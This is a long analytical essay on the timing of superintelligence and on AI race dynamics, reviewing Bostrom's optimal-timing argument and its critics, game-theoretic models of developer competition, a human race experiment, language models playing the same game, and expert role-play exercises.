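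If superintelligence is five years away and safety research lowers the risk by 10% a year until then, the best pause is 3.6 months for a starting risk of 20% and 1.3 years for a starting risk of 50%. If the world could also choose how fast to build the system, then in the 20% case it would do best to build it immediately and pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom's slogan for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that the world should build the system quickly and then take care over its release.

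These pauses end after 3.6 months or 1.3 years because he assumes that research slows down at those points. The advice to hurry also depends on researchers learning much less from today's models than from the finished system. Amodei's view that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little supports the idea that late pauses are worth more. But Amodei also thinks that extra time now would help greatly, which is a reason to slow down before superintelligence exists.

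Bostrom also models safety tests, which let developers launch sooner if the results are good and wait longer if they are bad. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and lowers the risk at launch from 23% to 21%. In another, it shortens the wait by two years and slightly raises the risk. He notes that tests are valuable only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

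His warning about pauses is that a bad one could be worse than none:

- A pause that comes too early may look pointless and make people less willing to pause later.
- Work may move to less careful developers or countries, or into secret military projects.
- Chips and algorithms may keep improving, so that AI advances in a dangerous leap when the pause ends.
- Enforcement may require a powerful system of control, and a temporary ban may become permanent.

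Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely any of these failures is, so his list helps in designing a pause but gives little help in deciding whether to have one. He finds a pause by the leading developer alone, using up its lead, relatively attractive because it needs no regulator and ends when a rival catches up. But he says any lead today is only a few months. A pause of 1.3 years would therefore need an agreement between developers or a law, which brings back the risks on his list. He stresses that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

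### Objections

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks requiring everyone on Earth to agree to superintelligence would be too much, but that developers should at least have the consent of a solid majority. A reader commenting on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* made a related objection to the comparison with surgery, saying that the analysis seemed to let a planner decide on the operation whatever the patient wanted. Bostrom replied that one can work out the risks and benefits of an operation and still leave the decision to the patient. This is a reasonable defence of doing the calculation, but it gives no developer the right to act on the result, because a person who would accept a 20% risk for themselves has no authority to accept it for eight billion others.

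Critics also object that the calculation ignores future generations. One reader argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on slim hopes of immortality, and humanity might already be extinct. Bostrom replied that the person-affecting view isn't his overall position, but that it may be part of a sound view and is worth studying separately. He added that governments act more like guardians of their living citizens than of everyone who might ever be born. Haggstrom considers this kind of defence evasive, since Bostrom chose to publish this half of the analysis and leave the other half for later. Bostrom acknowledges the paper's limits, but he calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that this holds only if future people don't count. The reader who objected to the surgery comparison expected others to quote the paper as general support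 for speed, and Bostrom conceded that this was plausible. The economics blog Marginal Revolution soon posted the abstract, including the slogan, in *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026).

Living people also want things besides their own survival. Bostrom argues that love for relatives roughly cancels out, because grandparents may accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake while grandchildren may want to hurry for their grandparents'. But many people also want humanity to continue after they die, and no opposite wish offsets this. Haggstrom expects that most people would refuse even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for living to 1,000, though he offers no survey to support this. On the other side, a reader cited research by Schubert and colleagues, whose participants did not regard human extinction as uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way, but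 neither this research nor Haggstrom's expectation establishes how much risk people would knowingly accept.

The benefits might also go to only a few people. Suppose one person in ten received the treatments and lived 1,400 more years, while everyone else kept their 40. The average would be 176 years, so the launch-or-never limit would still be 77%, even though nine people in ten would take the risk without gaining any extra years. Bostrom's argument that the poor should want to hurry fails if they would not get the treatments. He acknowledges that the leading country and the people behind a successful launch might gain more than others, but sets that question aside.

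Superintelligence might not be able to produce the treatments. If there is only a one in ten chance that it could, and everyone would share them, the limit is again 77%. If the chance is one in a hundred, the limit is 25%. Doubt about longevity must therefore be very strong to defeat the launch-or-never argument, as long as every extra year counts fully.

Longer lives might also come without superintelligence, through ordinary medicine or more limited AI. Bostrom agrees that this would change the answer. He thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for a much safer launch if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years. But he does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, and in his main tables he assumes that it won't happen.

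### Economic growth and people not yet born

The economist Charles Jones has studied a similar choice, in which the main reward is higher income. According to Bostrom's summary of this work, Jones argued in 2016 that safety is like a luxury good. As people get richer, extra income matters less to them but an extra year of life matters just as much, so a rich society may do best to slow its growth for the sake of safety. In a 2024 model, Jones asked how long a society should run an AI that speeds up growth but has the same chance of causing extinction every year. At a risk of 1% a year, for example, the chance of extinction would reach about a third after 40 years.

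In Jones's model, the amount of risk worth taking depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value. It increases greatly if AI also lowers death rates. A rich person has little reason to risk death for more money, but may have good reason to risk it for another century of life. Politicians who promise only growth can therefore justify much less risk from faster AI development than those who promise longer lives, especially in countries that are already wealthy.

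Bostrom himself reached a very different result in 2003, when he counted everyone who might ever live. He found that even very long delays can be best if they make extinction less likely. Suppose humanity could flourish for a billion years. A thousand-year delay would take up only a millionth of that time, so it would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than one in a million.

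The 2003 and 2026 results are compatible because they are calculated for different groups of people. Few people care only about those now alive, or care equally about everyone who might ever exist, and even a modest concern for future generations makes a large difference to how long a person could wait. In the worked example, a person with 40 years left who would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations could wait about eleven years instead of three. By then the risk of extinction would be below 2%.

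## What formal models say about races between developers

Bostrom's calculation assumes that one careful decision-maker could choose the launch date for everybody. In reality, several companies and at least two governments influence it, and each has to guess what the others will do. Economists and political scientists study such situations with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices. They specify the players, their options and what each outcome is worth to them, then look for an *equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own. An equilibrium can be bad for every player, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

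### Capability, safety and enmity

Much of the later work refers back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a *capability*, a random number between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI fails, it causes a disaster and every team gets a payoff of 0.

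A team values its own success at 1 and a rival's success at 1 minus its *enmity*, which is how much it minds losing. A team with enmity 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with enmity 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and one is 0.3 ahead. If the leader chooses safety level s, the other team can overtake it only by going just below s − 0.3. Winning that way is worth s − 0.3, because that is also its chance of success. Letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e), where e is enmity. The leader can therefore raise its safety until the two are equal:

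s − 0.3 = s × (1 − e), which gives s = 0.3/e

The leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A lead of 0.3 gives a safety level of 60% at half enmity and 30% at full enmity, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. The second team never wins in this equilibrium, but it makes the race more dangerous by being close enough to threaten the leader.

Armstrong and colleagues compare this case of public information with two others. With private information, each team knows only its own capability. With no information, teams don't know even their own capability. The researchers think this last case resembles real AI research, because teams know their resources but not how hard the problem is. The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas for capabilities between 0 and 2.

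| Teams and enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, full enmity | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, full enmity | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, half enmity | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, half enmity | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. With public information, this is because the top two of five teams tend to be closer together than two teams racing alone, and the average lead falls from 0.67 to 0.33. With no information, it is because a team in a crowded race is less likely to win, and so less likely to be ruined by its own carelessness.

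Information adds danger because a team cuts its precautions when it learns that it is weak or that a rival is just behind, and without that information it has no such reason to gamble. More teams usually mean more risk, but there is an exception. If capabilities range from 0 to 4, enmity is one half, and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%. This is because only weak teams take risks in that case, and the strongest of five teams is rarely weak.

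Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. A "windfall clause", in which firms promise to share any enormous profits from AI, would have a similar effect because losing the race would be less bad for a firm. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* concludes that firms gain most from joining one when competition is most dangerous.

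### Racing for a prize that isn't worth winning

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that companies can keep racing even if they expect the winner to be worse off than if nobody had raced. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. In the paper's model, each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of building AGI first. Safety lowers the chance that its AGI brings "doom", but slows the firm down. The winner gets a large prize, and doom harms every firm, including any that stayed out of the race.

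The numbers in this example are illustrative and don't come from their paper. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the others, doom is worth −200 to each firm, and whoever wins has a 40% chance of causing doom. Winning is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20, and losing is worth −0.4 × 200 = −80. All the firms would prefer that nobody built AGI, which would be worth 0. But if three equally fast firms race, each can expect −60 on average, while a firm that withdraws as the others continue can expect −80, so each firm stays in.

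In this example, winning has a positive value as long as the risk is below one third. If there are only a few firms, each may spend enough on safety to keep the risk below that level. Every additional firm shifts resources towards speed, and at some critical number of firms the expected value of winning falls below zero. Beyond that number, firms still race even though they would rather nobody won. Dziuda explained in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three researchers work, that a firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it takes part, so it may as well try to win.

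Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but they make it safer only when there are fewer firms than the critical number. Above that number, they make it more dangerous. This is likely because each firm compares winning with what it expects from the race as a whole. If the race is going well for everyone, extra resources bring a good future closer, which gives each firm more reason to protect it. If the race is going badly, richer rivals bring a bad outcome closer, and even a risky victory looks better than waiting for a rival's.

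This matters for a compute cap, a legal limit on the computing power used to train or improve models. In a crowded market, a cap could reduce risk, but among a few firms it might take away money they would have spent on safety. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. Nobody knows the critical number for real AI companies, so a government relying on this result would not know which policy to choose.

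Consolidation works more directly, because an industry with fewer firms puts less of its total resources into speed. It also gives the remaining firms more power, which anti-monopoly critics of a coordinated slowdown fear. Buterin's polls suggest that merging developers might also be unpopular, even if it made AI safer.

A commitment device lets a firm bind itself to a slower, safer course. If rivals believe the promise, they also slow down, and everyone can end up better off. A publicly funded project that puts safety first can have a similar effect on private firms. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that each of these policies helps only under some conditions.

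They also find that firms may want regulation for selfish reasons, since a rule that applies to every firm means none of them needs to cut safety to keep up. But a firm that wanted a cartel would ask for much the same rule, so the model doesn't settle Sacks's complaint. Two rules could slow the industry equally but differ greatly in how easily they let newcomers in.

### How much of the speed comes from competition

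Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues show the direction of competition's effect, and Gan (2026) estimates its size in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. His model covers a "takeoff period", which runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers decide what share of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. In the model, if they race, the period lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one rule holds all three to the same share, set to serve their joint interest, the period lasts 69 months and the chance is about 4%.

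Two forces cause the difference. Each developer gains from arriving before its rivals, and each counts only part of the danger that its speed creates for the others. Gan calculates the effect of each force by removing it from the model. Removing the contest to arrive first closes more than 90% of the gap in risk if it is removed before the other force, and less if it is removed after. The average over both orders is 65%. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, removing the contest before the other force closes 69% of the gap, and the average is 44%.

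The contest's share depends heavily on how Gan sets up the calculation. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research, then adjusts how sensitive the contest is to speed until they choose to do so. At that rate of research, an extra month's delay would reduce the total danger by 8.3 points on his scale. Impatience for profit and disregard for others' losses together account for developers giving up only 0.75 of those points, and he attributes the rest to the contest. Gan's method would also count hurry caused by engineers' enthusiasm or an executive's hope for cures as competition.

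The slower course is also more drastic than "pacing" suggests. Halving the research share from 50% to 25% lengthens the period from 18 months to only 22, because the developers' computing power keeps doubling every six months. By Gan's formula, stretching it to 69 months would require cutting the share to less than 0.1%, which would nearly stop capability research.

Gan applies the model to the White House accord of September 2026. He concludes that its audits could make developers more careful but would not slow them down, because each would still gain as much from being first. Even if every developer had to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, the chance of catastrophe would be 54% if they could use the rest to race. When one developer alone adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partway to that pace.

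Gan also finds that openness could work as well as a common rule. If all developers published their discoveries at once, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full effect of any danger it added. Gan accepts that real releases fall short of this ideal because they come late, companies keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read whatever they publish.

### When rivals restrain each other

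In all these models, players choose only once, whereas real developers can watch each other and change course. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' top speed. While the more capable firm's capabilities are ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster can happen at any time, and it would end both firms' profits.

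Suppose profits grow by 20% a year if both firms race, and safety advances at half the firms' top speed. If both slow to the pace of safety progress, they run no risk, but their profits grow by only 10% a year. Both are therefore better off slowing down if racing carries a constant disaster risk of more than about 10% a year.

Whether they actually pace depends on how large the risk is:

- When it is low, they race.
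- When it is high, racing can't last, because a firm would gain by stopping even if its rival carried on.
- In between, either outcome is stable. A firm races if it expects its rival to race, and paces if it expects its rival to pace.

The middle case is a problem of trust, unlike the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by racing whatever the other does. A credible promise or a public agreement could move the firms from racing to pacing without changing what they want. Faster safety research and greater patience also make pacing easier to sustain. Secrecy makes it harder, because a firm that hides its best models can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

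*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. It describes a "suicide region" in which firms invest and deploy as fast as they can even though they expect to lose by it. Even the prospect of existential catastrophe doesn't hold them back, as mutual destruction was supposed to do for both sides in the Cold War. The model differs from Fudenberg and Koh's mainly in its payoffs. In the suicide region, the winner takes nearly everything and latecomers get little, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms both keep earning as long as no disaster happens. A firm that expects years of profit has a reason to avoid disaster, and it can punish a rival that speeds up.

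States can also restrain rivals by sharing technology with them. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, uses the nuclear non-proliferation treaty as its example. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to seek them, and in return nuclear powers shared civilian technology. In the paper's model, the leading country in AI shares some of its discoveries, and the country behind gives up the most dangerous research.

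Money would not work as well as shared technology. The weaker country could take a single payment and keep racing. The leader would stop regular payments once it was too far ahead to be caught, and the weaker country would know this from the start. Shared technology keeps the weaker country close enough to rejoin the race if the leader stops sharing. When the rewards of dominance are high, the bargain works only if the gap between the two countries is neither too small nor too large. Armstrong and colleagues found that a big lead makes the leader safer, but in this model it can also remove the leader's reason to make a deal.

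Stafford, Trager and Allan Dafoe also modeled a race to put a risky technology into use. According to Fudenberg and Koh, players in that model can learn more by waiting, which gives even a country that distrusts its rival some reason to wait. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), governments choose between a complete pause and a race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. A country may be tempted to race if it is certain of winning, but less so if it is unsure who would win.

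### When a rule helps and when it harms

A rule can also make things worse. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses an evolutionary model, in which companies gradually copy whichever strategy earns more instead of planning ahead. A company either takes precautions or skips them to work faster, at the risk of an accident that wipes out its own gains.

Suppose skipping precautions makes a company 50% faster, and the final prize is so large that ordinary revenue hardly matters. Let p be the chance of an accident. Two careless companies reach the prize 1.5 times as fast as two careful ones, but keep it with probability 1 − p. Together they do better than the careful pair if 1.5 × (1 − p) is more than 1, or equivalently if p is below one third.

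Carelessness spreads well beyond that point, because a careless company always beats a careful one to the prize. If the prize is worth 1, a careless company earns 0.75 × (1 − p) per unit of time against another careless company and 1.5 × (1 − p) against a careful one. A careful company earns 0.5 against another careful company and nothing against a careless one. If a company is equally likely to face a careless or a careful rival, it earns more on average by being careless until p reaches about 78%.

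| Chance of an accident | Better for the companies together | What spreads without a rule | Effect of requiring precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Skipping precautions | Skipping precautions | Harmful |
| 33% to 78% | Taking precautions | Skipping precautions | Helpful |
| Above 78% | Taking precautions | Taking precautions | Little |

The top row makes precise the argument against regulation that a rule can hold back useful work when the danger is modest. But the 33% is right only if accidents hurt nobody outside the careless company. Including harm to outsiders, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, makes it worthwhile to require precautions at a much lower risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a later experiment in which people played a race of this kind.

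The form of a rule also matters. Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, models two firms that decide when to release a product that gets better and safer the longer they work on it. The first to release gets the larger share of the market, so both release too early. A minimum standard, such as a safety test that a model must pass, can fix this. A tax equal to the harm only partly helps, since a firm that pays it still wants to be first.

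A compulsory waiting period before release can backfire. Suppose two firms would each release a model after 12 months of work, and a new law makes them wait three months between declaring a model finished and releasing it. To avoid falling behind, each firm now declares its model finished after nine months. Both models come out on the same date as before, but with three months' less work.

That result depends on the assumption that work stops when the waiting period begins. The assumption may hold if a regulator insists on examining a fixed version of the model. But if the developer can repair faults that examiners find, the wait could make the model safer. The value of the 30 days of government access in Trump's June 2026 order therefore depends partly on what developers are allowed to change during that time.

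### Why the models disagree

Many of the disagreements between models stem from their assumptions about who suffers from a failure. In Han and colleagues' model, a careless company destroys only its own gains, so a high enough risk makes caution the better strategy. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a firm can't escape the danger by behaving well, so when the risk is high it may race even though it doesn't want the prize.

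Competition can improve safety when customers bear the harm. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studies a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several others build products with it. Competition generally leads the product makers to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. This supports Jensen Huang's view that companies earn trust through safety. But the model provider may invest too little because much of the benefit goes to others, and a frontier developer that sells access to its models is in the same position.

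*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that well-designed liability could deter a firm that isn't deterred by the fear of extinction. The firm can ignore a disaster that would ruin everyone equally, but it has to take account of damages that only it would pay. The failures of control that could cause extinction could also cause smaller accidents, so a firm that prevents those accidents to avoid lawsuits also makes extinction less likely.

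The models also differ on whether rivals should know each other's progress. Armstrong and colleagues find that ignorance is safest, because each team in their model chooses its safety level once and can use news that a rival is close only to cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh favor more openness, because firms in their model can respond later and can use the information to catch cheating, which makes restraint possible.

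Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, show that even without that second chance, countries that discover they are far apart compete less, while those that discover they are close cut safety drastically. On balance, public information is less risky than private information, except when a small advantage is enough to decide who wins. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a small advantage is always enough, because the highest score wins. Publishing test results might therefore reduce the risk in a race for market share but increase it in a race for a decisive military advantage.

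A third source of disagreement is whether safety work slows a developer down. Armstrong and colleagues, like Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, assume that any effort spent on safety is taken from speed. Qi assumes that more development makes a model both better and safer, so the only danger is haste. This assumption fits a chatbot that gives wrong answers better than a model whose hacking skill grows with its other abilities. Gan assumes that greater capability is itself dangerous and that a developer can keep learning about safety while it waits.

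Firms can also wait too long to deploy AI. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition sometimes makes firms deploy too early, especially when their technologies are similar. But firms may also hold back, hoping to learn from a rival's mistakes, and then too few enter the market. A government that assumes every competitive market is a race could slow firms that are already waiting for each other.

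### What no model can show

All these results follow from payoffs that the researchers chose. Nobody has measured how much OpenAI would mind losing to Anthropic, or how bad either company's directors think a catastrophe would be for them. Gan's model doesn't produce the assumed race if the risk at full speed is below about 12%, or if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months. Someone who expects a lower risk or a shorter takeoff than this therefore can't rely on his estimate of how much of the speed comes from competition.

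The models also assume that each company is a single decision-maker with one goal. At a real developer, investors may want returns while some of the staff sign letters asking for the means to slow down. A model can show that rational firms would race under certain conditions, but not that a particular company is racing for that reason, because vanity or curiosity could make it move just as fast.

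Most of these models leave out the people with the strongest reasons to want AI soon. Gan doesn't count benefits to customers or losses to anyone outside the industry. His common rule is best for three developers, but someone dying of a curable disease might reasonably reject it. Weighing that person's years of life against the risk to everyone else requires a calculation like Bostrom's.

The models support the third claim in the case for scrutiny, because they show how competition can push firms to move faster than any of them would like. They do not establish that a law would succeed where goodwill fails, so the fifth claim, that legal and technical limits can contain the pressure, needs other evidence. Gan compares a race with a rule that binds every developer, and assumes they all obey it. In practice, someone has to pass the rule and detect violations despite the same incentives that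 made it necessary.

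## What people do when placed in a simulated race

Real people may be more cautious or more trusting than the players in a formal model, and experimenters can test this by paying volunteers to race each other. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han did this with pairs of people recruited online, and published the results in July 2026 in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. The main predictions they had registered before collecting data failed. The finding in the title comes from patterns they looked for afterwards, so it is weaker evidence.

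### A race for two pounds

Two players each ran a company. In every round, they chose simultaneously between Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half. Unsafe also paid more immediately, whatever the rival did. After the fifth round, every round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average and neither player knew when it would end. The company with the most steps won a prize worth £2, and tied companies split it.

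A winner who had played Unsafe in every round had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything earned in the race, depending on the group. Playing Unsafe in only half the rounds halved that risk. Losers kept their small payments from each round, however often they had played Unsafe.

The table gives average earnings for players who make the same choice throughout, calculated from the game's payoffs.

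| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | £1.18 | £1.22 | £2.19 | £0.11 |
| 60% | £1.18 | £0.54 | £0.97 | £0.11 |
| 90% | £1.18 | £0.14 | £0.24 | £0.11 |

At a 10% maximum risk, a player earns more by playing Unsafe, whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, a player who is sure the rival will stay Safe earns more by staying Safe too, while one who expects the rival to play Unsafe earns more by doing the same. Fudenberg and Koh found this same problem of trust in the middle range of their model.

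### The predictions that failed

From the second round on, people chose Unsafe about 56% of the time, whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had expected them to play Safe more often at 90%. This may be because the best choice at both risk levels depended on what the rival would do, so players watched the rival and paid less attention to the size of the risk.

People who chose bolder gambles before the race were no more likely to play Unsafe, although the researchers had also expected attitudes to risk to matter. Each participant picked one of six gambles, which ranged from a certain 56p to a coin flip between 4p and £1.40.

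The researchers added the 10% group after the first results surprised them. Its members chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference from the other groups was statistically significant in a simple comparison of averages, but not in regressions that controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk. The groups played months apart and had different mixes of nationalities. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group. The experiment gives only weak evidence that even a large cut in risk makes people bolder.

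### What players responded to

The later analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the rival's previous move. For players in an average position who had just played Safe themselves, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high after a rival's Unsafe move (regression coefficient 0.607). A player who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time would choose it about 65% of the time.

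The same pattern means players were more likely to choose Safe after a rival had done so. Both restraint and haste can therefore spread, at least in a two-player race where each player sees the other's last move.

The evidence on falling behind is more fragile. When both players had just played Safe, each step behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third, which would turn a 50% chance into 57%. This result is barely statistically significant by the usual standard, and is not significant if each player's first move is excluded. In the same regression, players who had just chosen Unsafe were slightly more likely to repeat it when they were ahead. The paper's title is therefore too general, since falling behind was associated with Unsafe play mainly when both players had just played Safe.

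Early choices also persisted, though weakly. In the fullest regression, opening with Unsafe raised the odds of playing Unsafe later by about a quarter, but the effect was not statistically significant. In a simpler regression, the increase was about a third and was significant.

The regression that Fernández Domingos and Han planned in advance allows each pair of players its own general level of Unsafe play. In this regression, the coefficient for the rival's last move is 0.282, less than half its size in the main analysis, and narrowly misses significance. Players who had just chosen Unsafe were also much less likely to choose it again, a pattern that hardly appears in the main analysis. Some of what looks like copying may therefore be two players settling into the same habits.

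Neither regression establishes cause, because a bold player may provoke a rival into playing Unsafe and then keep playing boldly, which would look like a response to the rival. A cleaner test would pair people with a computer that switched to Unsafe at random moments.

### Four strategies and a lot of noise

To interpret the results, Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model like the one in *To regulate or not*, with four strategies for players to copy from each other:

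- *Always Safe* and *Always Unsafe* never change.
- *Conditionally Safe* opens with Safe, then copies the rival's previous move.
- *Conditionally Antisocial Safe* opens with Unsafe, then copies the rival's previous move.

Always Safe does badly because a rival can exploit it with little risk. In a nine-round race, a player who opens with Unsafe and then copies an Always Safe rival wins by half a step and takes the whole prize. That player's risk is less than 7%, even if the maximum risk is 60%, because they played Unsafe only once.

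When players copy success reliably, Always Unsafe dominates at a maximum risk of 10%, the strategy that opens with Unsafe and then copies dominates at 60%, and Conditionally Safe dominates at 90%. The last result is partly due to a rule that the player who finishes second avoids the risk altogether, whereas a real company in second place that cuts corners can still have a disaster. Against an Always Unsafe rival, a Conditionally Safe player falls half a step behind in the first round, plays Unsafe for the rest of the race, and finishes second. That earns about 33p, compared with 14p for a player who ties by always playing Unsafe.

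Participants' choices also varied much less with risk than the model predicts. If players reliably copy strategies that earn more, the model predicts Unsafe play of 99%, 98% and 2% at the three risk levels, according to a reconstruction in *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026). The participants' rates were 64%, 56% and 56%. The model comes close to these rates only when copying is very unreliable. In the best-fitting version, a player who finds a strategy that earns £1 more adopts it only 62% of the time, compared with 50% if the choice were random. With so much noise, the model shows that conditional strategies could produce results like these, but it is not strong evidence that participants used them.

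### Earlier contests

The two players in every pair competed for a prize, so the experiment has no group without competition for comparison. It can show how people behave during a race but not how much more carefully they would have behaved without one.

Earlier experiments on tournaments, in which pay depends on rank, come closer to answering that question. According to Fernández Domingos and Han, participants often take more risks when doing so improves their rank, when they are unlikely to win otherwise, and when the winner takes more of the prize. Similarly, a football team that is a goal down in the last minute sends its goalkeeper forward, because losing by two goals is no worse than losing by one. The effect varies with the rules of the contest, with gender, and with whether someone has recently won or lost.

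These studies support the claim that competition itself encourages risk, but few of them resemble a technology race. Daniel Zizzo's 2002 patent-race experiment was a repeated race under uncertainty. Fernández Domingos and Han added a choice that sped up progress but also built up danger, which is the trade-off that matters most for AI.

### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, gave the two-player game to seven AI language models, with the same rules and prizes as for human participants. Over the first five rounds, the humans chose Unsafe 56% of the time. GPT-5-nano chose it 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33%, GPT-5.4-nano 54%, and three Gemini models between 73% and 83%.

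Models and people could also behave differently even when their averages were similar. GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human one, but its rival's last move barely predicted its choices. Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high, which is how the researchers had originally expected people to behave. Individual people varied more than any of the models.

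Some instructions described the company's executive, on a six-level scale from very cautious to very bold. Changing the description from very cautious to very bold raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. If developers let AI agents decide how much testing to do, the agents' instructions might matter more than their position in the race.

GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time in races with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, so its unsafe choices did not rise steadily with the number of players. This doesn't refute the formal models in which more competitors make a race riskier, because adding players to this game also changes the payoffs.

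It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. The researchers tested this in detail only with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time. Larger models may do much better, but a model that loses track of who is ahead can't be responding to its position, even if its moves look strategic.

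### From two pounds to an AI company

The most obvious difference between the human experiment and a real race is the amount of money involved. Participants received a fixed £2 and could earn up to £5 more, while the head of an AI company may have billions of pounds and a reputation at stake. Higher stakes could make people either more careful or bolder, since they have more to lose and more to win.

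A more serious difference is that a setback in the game hurt only the winner, while the case for scrutiny concerns harm to other people. Some participants who gambled with their own £2 might have refused to gamble with a stranger's, while others might have gambled more because someone else would bear the loss. The game can't show which response is more common.

The experiment's instructions described a "technological race" without mentioning AI, and labelled the options SAFE and UNSAFE. Those labels may have made some people more careful than they would be at work, where they might describe skipping a test as meeting a deadline.

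Players had no regulator and could not talk, make promises or sign agreements. This helped isolate the pressure of the race, but the experiment therefore did not test any remedy. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest more transparency, monitoring and credible commitments to safety. Their participants could already see the rival's previous move, earnings, risk and progress. To learn whether this transparency helps, the researchers would need a second group without that information.

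### Role-play with experts

Role-playing exercises include much of what the experiment leaves out. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), teams in the exercise Intelligence Rising usually play the American and Chinese governments and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and a game takes four to five hours. The players can include people who have made real decisions of this kind. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where the most advanced chip factories are.

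In that episode, informed people under competitive pressure chose to impose the export ban, which shows that such people may try to hold a rival back as well as move faster themselves. The higher risk of invasion, however, was the moderator's ruling, so it is evidence of what the organisers believed about the world.

In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) looked for recurring patterns in 43 games of Intelligence Rising played over four years. They relied on the experience of the people who ran the games, and Gruetzemacher helped to create the game. Facilitators can notice things that a count of moves would miss, such as how a deal failed, but they may also notice what they designed the game to teach. The paper also tells policymakers that AI poses many large-scale risks, from disinformation to unfair treatment, which may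 well be true but isn't something a game can establish.

The research institute RAND runs a different kind of exercise, in which players act as senior American national security officials and recommend a response to an AI crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes one scenario, called "Two Moonshots". Girven, a member of the team, counted 52 sessions of about two hours each, across nine scenarios. All the players advise the same government, so these sessions can show how experts reason about a rival but not how two rivals react to each other.

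## How developers have behaved under competition

Staff at an AI company have far more at stake than volunteers playing for £2, but their reasons for hurrying are harder to tell apart. The best available evidence of competition's effect is a developer's own statement that it changed a safety rule because of competition. A rushed launch is weaker evidence, since managers can have other reasons for a deadline. Carelessness in a competitive industry is weaker evidence still.

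### Safety rules that depend on rivals

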